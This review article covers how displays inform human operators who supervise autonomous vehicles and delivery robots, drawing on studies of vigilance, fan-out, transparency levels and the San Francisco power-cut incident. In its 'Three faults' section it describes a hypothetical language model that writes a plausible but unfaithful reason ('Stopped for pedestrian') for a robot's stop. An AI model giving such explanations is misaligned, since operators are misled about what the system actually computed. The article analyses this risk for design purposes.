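# Showing operators what autonomous vehicles and robots are deciding: display design and misleading visual explanations

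## What operators do and what their displays show

Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots steer themselves for most of a journey, but human operators still supervise them, help them past situations their software cannot handle, and sometimes take the controls. Some operators sit in the vehicle, while others work at a distance and watch a screen. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), a field test of remote driving with a car-sized vehicle, describes what remote operators lose. The picture arrives late, the field of view is narrow, and they can neither feel the vehicle's movements nor hear what is around it. What they believe about the machine therefore comes largely from the display. Designing that display is a problem in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It is also a problem in robotics, because a designer who wants to show what a vehicle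 is about to do has to know where in the software to find that information.

### Four jobs, four decisions

An on-board safety operator has to decide whether to take over, often within seconds. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a "test driver" in the driver's seat who watches the road, supervises the system and can take control immediately. This operator can at least check the screen against the road outside. Human operators sometimes accompany pavement robots on foot. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found them quietly following delivery robots that appeared to be travelling unassisted.

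A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. The assistant decides what to answer. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four forms of help: the assistant may correct what the vehicle has perceived, work out a path with the software, set waypoints, or specify a whole trajectory. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox have both chosen remote assistance.

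A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, which requires continuous decisions, each based on an up-to-date picture. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's system, not by whether the operator uses a steering wheel or a mouse. Driving software senses, plans and acts. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the operator is assisting; if it goes directly to the controllers or to the steering and brakes, the operator is driving. In the paper's example, a vehicle cannot interpret something on the road ahead, which may be only a shadow. The operator turns a steering wheel to go round it or presses a pedal to go over it, and the software can treat either action purely as information about what the thing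 is. Operators at such a desk need to know which arrangement is in force, because turning the wheel may either advise the software or control the vehicle directly.

Assistance can be risky. An assistant who marks an area as drivable may cause the vehicle to ignore an object it had detected there, and its collision avoidance may then fail. Shi and colleagues therefore require continuous monitoring whenever advice takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which it was designed. Under German law, the "technical supervisor" may release a manoeuvre or suggest another, but the vehicle must verify it and may reject it. Remote driving has been legal on German public roads only since December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years.

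*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that reaches a construction site, calls an operator and proceeds with the operator's guidance. If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the automation is already outside the conditions in which it can be trusted to stop safely. An operator deciding whether to begin such a passage therefore has good reason to want the state of the connection on the screen.

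A supervisor of several machines must first decide where to look, and then whether to step in. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of operators' eye movements, describes a common arrangement in which camera feeds from several robots appear side by side on one screen. Some supervisors watch continuously, while others wait for alerts and respond to exceptions. For a display designer, monitoring is a distinct job because human attention is limited, and a screen that serves one robot well may draw attention away from another that needs help. Shi and colleagues would not define monitoring as a separate kind of remote operation, reasonably enough, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to detect or react to. The same person may also supervise ten robots until one requests help, then act as its remote assistant for a minute.

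Regulators are still defining these terms. California's definitions of remote assistant and remote driver took effect as part of a package that the department announced in April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In June, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Two months earlier, the research group WMG had counted 19 references to remote activity in the UN document and a definition for only one of them, remote termination. In its submission, summarised by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), WMG asked for definitions of monitoring, assistance and intervention.

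### From sensor data to a planned path

Shi and colleagues describe a self-driving machine's software as a chain of modules that leads from an image to a turn of the wheels, with each module using the previous one's output. The right-hand column below lists common ways to show each output on a screen.

| Stage | What the software produces | How a screen can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Camera pictures; points from lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Video; a cloud of points seen from above |
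| Perception | The vehicle's own position; surrounding objects, with their type and location | A marker on a map; labelled boxes |
| Prediction | Where each object is likely to be next | Arrows or faint future positions |
| Behaviour planning | A chosen action, such as waiting or overtaking | A word or symbol |
| Path planning | A collision-free line for that action | A line or band on the ground |
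| Trajectory planning | The speed along that line | Colours on the line; a stopping point |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Gauges |

Most of this is fairly easy to draw, but the reason for a choice is harder. A line on the ground shows the path the planner selected, but not the paths it rejected or why it rejected them.

Lines that look alike on a display can also mean different things. All three displays that Kuczma and colleagues tested had a projected path calculated from the current steering angle, which shows a remote driver where the vehicle will go if the wheel stays where it is. In another arrangement, described by Shi and colleagues, the vehicle proposes a path and the remote driver follows it by hand. A remote assistant may instead see a path that the vehicle will follow once someone approves it. Operators cannot tell which of these a coloured band on the road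 represents unless the designer makes the difference visible.

The data that the vehicle's software uses also changes before it reaches the operator's screen. The vehicle has to compress sensor data for the network, and the operator's workstation decodes it and may alter it again. Some of these changes are deliberate and helpful. Kuczma and colleagues, for example, used a filter with a height threshold of 0.2 metres to separate ground-level points from the rest of the lidar cloud, so as not to overload their drivers. If a display hid everything that such a filter classed as ground, it might also hide a low kerb.

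Some systems replace the separate modules with a single "end-to-end" model, trained to go from sensor data to driving output. Brettin and colleagues argue that such a model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. But it may not produce a list of objects for a display to draw, so the developer has to get one from the model by some additional means, and then find out whether it corresponds to anything the model used when it chose the path.

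### A robot stops on the pavement

Delivery robot companies differ in how much they rely on human help. R&D World contrasts Coco, which uses human assistance to expand sooner, with Starship Technologies, which aims for more than 99% autonomy and keeps remote assistance as a fallback.

A delivery robot comes to a pallet of building material blocking most of the pavement. The gap between the pallet and a garden wall is 90 centimetres wide, and the robot needs 80. But a loose plastic sheet hangs from the pallet into the gap, and the perception software has classed it as solid, so it treats the gap as only 55 centimetres wide. A man with a pushchair is approaching from the other side. The robot stops and sends a request, and a remote assistant opens its feed. The assistant can send the robot through, keep it waiting, choose another route or ask a colleague to go and move something.

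On the camera view, the assistant sees the pallet, the man and the sheet, and recognises the sheet as plastic at once because it is flapping. The width of the gap is harder to judge. Flat video lacks depth, as Kuczma and colleagues note, and remote operators find it difficult to estimate the distance to obstacles from it. The assistant also can't tell from the video why the robot stopped, because the picture would look the same whether the cause was the pallet, the man or a fault in a wheel motor.

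The map adds the robot's position, the rest of its route, and a crossing 40 metres back that leads to the opposite pavement. It doesn't show the pallet, which arrived after the map was made. The status panel shows that the robot is waiting for assistance, its motors are working, its battery is at 38% and the latest picture is 0.4 seconds old. The assistant can therefore rule out a breakdown and assume that the man with the pushchair is about where he appears to be.

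The overlay (graphics drawn on the camera picture) puts a box round the pallet and another round the man, with an arrow for his predicted movement. The planned path ends a metre short of the pallet. The pallet's box extends to include the plastic sheet, so the assistant can see the perception software's mistake for the first time. The overlay accurately shows what the software has detected, including the error.

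The last element is a written reason: "Free width 0.55 m; required width 0.80 m." It is quick to read and, unlike the boxes and arrows, shows which test the gap failed. On its own, it would probably persuade the assistant to turn the robot round, because 0.55 metres sounds like a fact about the pavement. Together with the bulging box, it suggests that the sheet is the problem. The assistant can wait for the man to pass, mark the sheet as passable and send the robot through, but should keep watching because the robot is now ignoring something it detected.

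### Situation awareness and transparency

By the end of this, the assistant has situation awareness, which means a grasp of what is going on. It has three levels. The first is perceiving what is present, here a pallet, a plastic sheet, a man and a stationary robot. The second is understanding what it means, which is that the robot has stopped because it has classified the plastic sheet as an obstacle. The third is anticipating what comes next. The man will reach the gap in a few seconds, and the robot will stay where it is until someone answers. An assistant can do well on the first level and fail on the second, and a bigger or sharper camera picture would not have helped explain why this robot stopped.

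California DMV rules now require a company that wants to test or deploy driverless vehicles to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must describe the data that remote assistants receive and how those data promote situational awareness. It must also give the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant. Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect.

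Situation awareness is a property of the operator, while transparency is a property of the display. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish two nearly opposite senses of "transparency". In the "seeing-through" sense, the user stops noticing a transparent system, as when a remote-controlled arm responds so promptly that the operator seems to be handling the object directly. In the "seeing-into" sense, a transparent system is conspicuous because the display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Research on supervising automation mostly needs the second sense, and "transparency" has that meaning from here on.

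The what, the why and the next correspond roughly to the three levels of awareness, and many designers have used this correspondence. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used displays based on one such scheme, the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model. In one of them, the interface for an autonomous member of an infantry squad showed its current resources at the first level, its priorities at the second, and the expected effect on its future resources at the third. The correspondence can guide design, but it doesn't guarantee that an operator will understand the situation. A display can contain all three kinds of information while the operator is looking at another robot. A safety operator in the driver's seat can also understand a situation through the windscreen, without the display.

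### Three faults

An operator can form a wrong belief about the machine in three ways, and each needs a different fix. Variations on the delivery robot example illustrate all three.

The display may be false or out of date. Suppose the video froze 12 seconds ago, when the gap was empty, but the status panel still shows the word "live". The assistant reads the screen correctly and sends the robot forward, but the man with the pushchair is now in the gap. A reliable indicator of the video's age might have prevented this, whereas more training for the assistant would not have.

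Operators may also misread a display that is accurate, current and complete. For example, a traffic cone a metre in front of a pallet can look on a flat screen as if it were beside the pallet. The operator sets waypoints on that assumption, and the robot clips the cone. The remedy is to change how the display shows depth or how operators learn to judge it.

The third fault is a plausible explanation that does not match what the system computed. For example, the written reason may come from a separate language model that looks at the camera picture and writes "Stopped for pedestrian." There is a pedestrian, and robots do stop for pedestrians, so the assistant believes it and waits. The man passes, but the robot stays where it is. The planner had rejected the gap because of the plastic sheet, and the man had played no part in the decision. Researchers call the missing property faithfulness,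 the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the decision. This fault is the hardest of the three for an operator to catch, because the camera view confirms that a pedestrian is there but cannot show whether the robot stopped for him.

The distinction also matters after an accident. A recording of the screen shows what was in front of the operator, but it is not enough to identify which fault occurred. An investigator has to compare it with the vehicle's log to find a false display, and with the operator's account of what they thought the picture meant to find a misreading. An unfaithful explanation is harder to find, because the investigator needs the inputs and intermediate results that led to the decision, and the log contains those only if someone chose to store them.

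## How much an operator can take in

An accurate, up-to-date display can still fail if the operator is tired or has only ten seconds to understand a street they have never seen. Much of what researchers know about these limits comes from related jobs such as flying, train driving and air traffic control. Studies of remote vehicle operators and robot supervisors are fewer, and most are small.

### Vigilance and the out-of-the-loop problem

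Supervisors of reliable machines spend most of a shift without seeing a problem, and their vigilance tends to decline. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines this "vigilance decrement" as a falling likelihood of identifying rare but relevant events the longer someone monitors. Railways have tried to guard against it with pedals or buttons that drivers must press to confirm they are awake. But drivers learn to press them automatically, and keep doing so correctly after their awareness of the situation has dropped. An on-screen box asking remote operators to confirm their presence would probably have the same weakness.

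Operators' performance can also decline when they have nothing to do. While steering, drivers constantly predict the results of their movements and correct them, which keeps their picture of the road up to date. Supervisors don't get this practice, so when the automation fails they may struggle to find the cause or choose the right response. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disengagement from declining vigilance. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. The screen showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. Every 8 to 92 seconds, one value moved well outside its usual range for three seconds, and the volunteer had to judge whether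 the autopilot had followed a simple rule. The researchers used the length of each wait to produce disengagement and the time on the task to produce a decline in vigilance.

After longer waits, the volunteers responded slightly more slowly, and their eyes moved less and rested longer in one place. If the fitted slope is in seconds, responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. As the task went on, the main change was that the volunteers blinked more often and for longer. Their answers became neither slower nor less accurate, with about 90% correct throughout.

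This result is less reassuring because the researchers removed trials with no response, about a tenth of the total, before analysing accuracy, and a vigilance decrement should produce missed events. A wait of 92 seconds is also short compared with the 20 minutes that an operator's robots may run at a time.

A workstation that could detect when an operator's attention drifts would be useful. Ficarella and colleagues used eye movements alone to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow, with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Air traffic control has studied the problem for longer, but the review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* found no predictive model of vigilance validated on live operations. Companies can't derive a safe shift length for remote supervisors from this research.

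### Missed changes and working memory

Operators normally notice a change on a screen because something flickers or moves. If the change happens during a blink, or while they are looking at another panel, they miss the flicker or movement and can notice the change only by comparing the new picture with their memory of the old one. Psychologists call the failure to notice "change blindness", and it can affect people who are fully alert. It may explain some of the missing responses in the autopilot experiment, since each change lasted only three seconds, but the data don't show whether a volunteer missed the change or saw it and failed to judge it in time.

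Explicit alerts are the usual remedy when operators have too much to watch. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked novices to supervise three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, another robot strayed from its route. In half the conditions, a list beside the map also displayed a warning; in the other half, participants had to spot the deviation themselves. Participants were more likely to look at the alerts when the display showed them explicitly. The total number of problems was the same with three robots as with six, so the larger group only gave participants more places to look.

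Where an alert appears also matters. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tracked the gaze of 23 people guiding simulated cars through road works. Participants mostly watched the large central view of the car they were guiding and paid very little attention to the panel on the left, where new requests for help appeared. An operator focused on one vehicle may therefore need some sign of a new request inside the view they are already using.

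Switching between vehicles also loads working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. It holds only a few items, and new ones displace old ones. An operator who leaves one robot to help another has to remember where the first was, what it was waiting for and what they had meant to do about it. Many interfaces add to this load. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of drones, describes how operators with separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps must mentally align the views, rotating one from memory to match another.

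Participants in Colley's experiment received between one and four requests at the same moment and had two minutes to deal with them. They could control one car and watch a second, while any others stayed in the list. On a 20-point scale, average workload rose from 5.50 with one request to 9.54 with four. The method of guiding the cars made almost as much difference. Workload averaged 9.74 when people drew a path by hand and 6.06 when they chose from paths the system suggested. One likely reason is that the suggested paths were on the screen, so people only had to recognise a good one. However, the experiment did not test memory directly, and its participants were young novices working without network delay.

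### Using touch as well as sight

If an operator's eyes are already busy, a designer can try conveying information through touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared screens with a vest containing 40 vibrating motors. Their 18 participants, all postgraduate students or research staff, monitored a simulated car in some trials and a simulated drone in others. They used the screens alone, the vest alone, and both together.

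Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful travel. A sound then marked the start of the hazard, and up to three other vehicles approached from random directions at 15 metres per second. When participants wore the vest, a one-second vibration indicated the direction of each vehicle. Participants had no time limit. When they felt ready, they pressed a key and reported aloud how many hazards there had been, where they were and in what order they came.

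After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload. The awareness score is the sum of their ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, minus their rating of how demanding the situation was. Scores can range from −23 to 67.

| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
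| Awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

(The paper's text gives 23.69 for the car with both, but the component ratings add up to the 25.45 in its table.)

Across the two vehicles, awareness ratings were significantly higher with the vest, alone or with the screens, than with the screens alone. Interface type did not significantly affect workload. Awareness was lower and workload higher with the drone than with the car, but this difference can't be attributed to flying alone. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone and only eight around the car, and the drone's vibration code was more complicated.

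Ratings like these can show how people experienced the same task with different equipment, and whether equipment that made them feel more aware also made the task feel more effortful, but not whether anyone knew where the hazards were. The spoken reports could have helped to answer that, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them. They also cite an earlier comparison in which this questionnaire was more closely associated with confidence, while a method that pauses the task to ask questions measured what people knew.

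Another problem is that the formula subtracts demand, so an interface can score higher simply by feeling easier. Participants did not rate their understanding significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, and someone facing three dark monitors can feel where a hazard is without knowing what it is. The vest also used the simulator's data on which vehicles were approaching. A real operator's vest would depend on the machine's own perception software, so it would sometimes vibrate for nothing or fail to vibrate when it should. The study justifies testing vibration further, preferably with a measure of correct answers, but not yet relying on it.

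### Accepting automated advice

Operators also have to decide how much to trust the automation's output. Bahodi and colleagues distinguish two ways of trusting it too readily. Complacency is failing to monitor a system carefully, while automation bias is following its wrong advice without noticing the mistake. Both can lead to overreliance, which means accepting wrong output.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who relied too heavily on automation paid less attention to evidence that contradicted it. In a visual search, highlighting an object can also lead people to stop looking, because they assume the software has found everything. Similarly, if an overlay on a robot's camera picture draws boxes round two pedestrians, the operator may not look for a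 third.

Smith and colleagues tested 36 military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects, first without help while still alert, and then in three sessions with automatic cues as they grew more tired. The cues included false alarms and missed some real targets. Accuracy with the cues remained stable, but participants became worse at judging when they were right, and their trust in the cues fell. This matters on real missions because confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate. A tired remote assistant might similarly give good answers on average but fail to recognise when to ask a colleague.

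Nobody searched without cues while tired, so the experiment doesn't show that the cues protected people from fatigue. The stable overall accuracy also doesn't show how often people accepted a false cue.

Operators can also ignore good advice, so making them generally more suspicious would not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an aid that missed 20% of targets and had a false alarm rate of 40%. When it made mistakes on easy targets, people trusted and used it less, even if it was perfect on the difficult ones, where they needed it most. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Bahodi and colleagues cite research in which people used automated recommendations more when they had less time to decide, and another study in which people followed them more when they had longer.

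### The time needed to grasp a scene

A remote assistant often joins a situation that began without them. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, collected estimates of how long people take to understand a road scene. In one experiment, participants needed to watch 7 to 20 seconds of video before they could reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. Other studies found that drivers took about 8 seconds to notice hidden or developing hazards, and about 12 seconds to feel safe taking over in a simulator.

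People can recognise the general content of a picture in a fraction of a second, so an operator will know almost at once that there is a lorry at a junction. Working out what the lorry is doing takes much longer. In the pavement robot example, the man with the pushchair would reach the gap in a few seconds, possibly before a newly connected assistant had worked out where everything was.

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the scene, so a short takeover time does not show that the driver understands it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies of drivers inside the vehicle, found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. That mean is well below the 7 seconds people needed to reproduce a traffic layout, though the tasks differ and a driver on board may already know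 something about the road. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites studies in which fast first responses went together with poorer steering or speed control.

A remote operator also has to wait for the video to arrive. Colley and colleagues cite an argument that requiring a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds would be unsafe, and that takeovers should be limited to vehicles travelling below 10 miles per hour or already stopped at the roadside. That argument favours software that slows or stops the vehicle before requesting help, unless the stopped vehicle would be a danger.

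### Fan-out: how many machines can one person handle?

These limits have a direct commercial consequence, because remote operation saves labour only if one person can look after several machines. The usual estimate is "fan-out", a formula by Olsen and Wood. It uses the time a machine can run acceptably without help and the time each intervention takes:

**Fan-out = (time unaided ÷ time per intervention) + 1**

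Suppose a delivery robot runs for 20 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes the operator 40 seconds. While one robot runs unaided, the operator can help 30 others (1,200 seconds ÷ 40 seconds), for a total of 31 robots.

This calculation assumes that the operator notices each request immediately, understands it at once and is always free to answer. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two delays to the intervention time in the divisor. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a second machine has to wait while the operator helps the first. A machine may also wait because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. If waiting and orientation add 20 seconds to each request, the result is 1,200 ÷ 60 + 1, or 21 machines. Twenty seconds is not a pessimistic estimate, given how long people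 need to understand a traffic scene.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones on two screens. Including the delays reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was loss of situation awareness. Capacity fell by 36% even when the system was highly automated and involved the operator only for exceptions. More automation shortened the queues, but an operator who had lost track of the drones still took time to notice that one needed help.

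Cummings and Mitchell stress that their formula gives an upper limit, so even 21 robots is a maximum. In the first calculation, an operator with 31 robots would be busy every second of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the operator below that level would reduce 31 robots to 21, before allowing for any delays.

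Fan-out also depends heavily on the machine and the task. In a simulated search and rescue mission, *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By the formula, an operator could leave the planning robot alone for only 1.3 times as long as each interaction took. Modern delivery robots may have a much higher fan-out, but a company needs to measure both durations in its own operation before using fan-out to decide how many people to employ.

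### When many machines ask at once

Fan-out uses averages, so it does not account for when requests arrive. On the figures above, an operator with 21 robots receives about one request a minute. This is manageable if the requests are evenly spaced, but if all 21 robots stop in the same minute, the last one waits more than 13 minutes, even if every answer takes only 40 seconds. Whatever stops them all at once may also make them need help more often. If the time between requests falls from 20 minutes to two, basic fan-out falls from 31 machines to four.

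Colley's experiment created a small version of this problem by sending all the requests at once. People missed more requests as the number of requests increased, and stopped cars waited longer for attention. Missed requests rose especially sharply when people with four cars had to draw each path by hand.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

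Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that it had detected some signal failures as early as noon, and that its vehicles had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., it said, requests from vehicles rose well above their usual volume and responses slowed. Some vehicles stayed at junctions where the signals were out, waiting for an answer, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

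Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle continued by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion and for other reasons, so it does not measure the effect of slow remote assistance. It also counts stops rather than vehicles. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described "over 1500" robotaxis as stalled, almost twice the number of vehicles Waymo reported in the area.

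The city's records show a second queue, on the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo vehicle also blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but acknowledged that it was difficult to separate the vehicles' effects from those of the power cut.

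These accounts support the point about averages, since Waymo itself attributes the delayed responses to a surge in requests. They don't show whether a better display would have helped or whether there were too few operators. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders can't compare its staffing with a fan-out estimate. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

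The assumption that each machine's problem is independent also failed for the robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one vehicle before another could move. A list ordered by waiting time would not show this. The operator would need a map showing which vehicles were blocking each other, an ambulance or a junction.

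Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a whole area as having lost power. Marking an area gives the vehicles context that should make them ask less often, so one decision can replace many separate confirmations. The company also told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

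## Choosing how much of the system's reasoning to show

Everything on a screen takes some of the operator's limited attention, so designers have to decide which parts of the software's reasoning are worth showing. The usual test is whether extra information improves decisions. An operator can mistakenly accept bad advice or reject good advice, and a display may reduce one mistake without affecting the other. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while the operator accepts as much bad advice as before.

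### The transparency levels

Many experiments on this question use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Jessie Chen and colleagues developed it in 2014 by asking what a machine's display should contribute to each of the three levels of situation awareness (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*).

Level 1 shows the machine's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasons for that action, such as constraints, risks and trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

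Chen and colleagues did not require a screen to show all three levels, although the numbering suggests that a good one should. An operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result. Experimenters, however, have nearly always added the levels cumulatively. If people do better with all three than with the first alone, it is unclear whether the reasons or the forecast helped them.

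### What each level adds to one screen

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen on which an operator chooses one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. A map shows both vehicles, their routes, and their scores for time to arrive, how easily others could discover them, and fuel use, with lower scores being better. A separate panel shows the importance of each score as a percentage. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, each with a number showing its effect on a score. A symbol matters only if it lies on a vehicle's route. The software recommends one vehicle as Plan A, and the operator accepts it or chooses the other as Plan B.

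Suppose the choice is between a drone and a ground vehicle, with these scores:

| | Importance | Drone | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to arrive | 40% | 24 | 32 |
| Discoverability | 40% | 45 | 25 |
| Fuel use | 20% | 30 | 40 |

The software recommends the drone because it is better on time and fuel, which together count for 60%. But the software doesn't account for a thunderstorm on the drone's route that adds 14 minutes, so the drone will take 38 minutes. The ground vehicle is therefore better on time and discoverability, which together count for 80%, and the operator should reject the advice.

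At level 1, the screen shows the recommendation and the importance of each score. To find the mistake, the operator has to work through the map, add the storm's 14 minutes and compare the vehicles again.

Level 2 adds a small table that marks the drone as "better" on time and fuel and "poorer" on discoverability. The operator now knows that the recommendation depends on the drone arriving first, and can check the time score before the others.

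Level 3 adds a bar chart of the scores the software expects after allowing for the weather. If the software had included the storm, a storm symbol and "+14" would appear above the drone's bar. The symbol is missing, so an operator who notices the storm on the map can find the error without arithmetic. However, the chart also outlines the better bar for each score in green, so an operator who looks only at the outlines will see the wrong plan confirmed.

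This bar chart shows a forecast (the arrival time) and a reason (the conditions used to predict it). Other researchers have divided the levels differently, and Bhaskara found that the amount of information at each level varied across studies. Comparing what people saw is therefore safer than comparing level numbers.

### Reasons that expose bad advice

In the experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants defended a military base with a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software proposed a Plan A and a Plan B. Participants had to compare the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities while remembering messages received beforehand, only half of which were relevant.

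The simplest display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the reasons for them, in a text box and in a diagram whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. The fullest also marked what the software was unsure about, such as how fog would affect speed. When the software's advice was right, participants who saw the reasons accepted it 87% of the time, 11 percentage points more than with the plans alone. Adding the uncertainty information raised this only to 89%. According to Bhaskara, response times and workload did not change, so showing the reasons had no obvious drawback.

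*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on complacent behaviour, conducted for the US Army. The researchers measured complacency mainly by counting how often people accepted wrong advice. Each experiment had 60 participants, divided into three groups. They supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while looking for threats on camera feeds and answering their commander's questions. Over three missions, the software suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong.

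In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the planned route but nothing about the alternative. The commander sent messages confirming whether a hazard was real or had cleared. One group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended." Another also saw the reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog." The last group also saw the age of the report, for instance one hour. Even this version, the most detailed, did not reach level 3 of the SAT model, because it contained no forecast.

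The second experiment showed possible hazards on both routes. The software's reasons became much longer, listing every hazard and how much weight it carried.

| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards on planned route only** | | |
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| With reason and report's age | 2.65 | 0.75 |
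| **Hazards on both routes** | | |
| Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| With reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| With reasons and report's age | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, adding a short reason cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 54% to 19% and did not significantly change how often people rejected right ones. Wright and colleagues describe similar findings by Mercado and colleagues, in which reasons also reduced the bias towards accepting automated advice. The short reason probably helped because participants could tell from it which of the commander's messages to check. If the reason was to avoid fog, but the commander had written that the fog had cleared, the suggestion was wrong.

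Adding the report's age undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age made the reason ambiguous. Participants could see that a report was four hours old, but they couldn't tell from that alone whether to ignore it. Showing the age of data can still help operators who know what it implies. A remote assistant who knows that a 12-second-old picture is useless for judging a pedestrian's position can act on that number at once.

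In the second experiment, showing the reasons did not significantly change how often participants accepted wrong suggestions or rejected right ones. Without the reasons, participants accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, but they also rejected about 31% of the right ones, up from 7%, and their overall score was slightly lower. Knowing the hazards on both routes seems to have made people more willing to overrule the software, but no better at choosing when to do so. This comparison between experiments is only suggestive, because the second had different participants and a harder task.

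Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing among these displays. In the first experiment, they made the best decisions when the system gave the short reason, but they rated that version the least usable. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another vehicle-management screen, found a similar mismatch. When the screen showed uncertainty, performance improved but usability appeared to fall.

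### Detail that increases agreement

Results from the University of Western Australia's experiments with the two-vehicle screen are less encouraging about wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested 193 people on 120 missions each. The software was fully correct on 65% of missions for half of the participants and on 90% for the others. The remaining missions included wrong recommendations as well as small errors that left Plan A the better choice.

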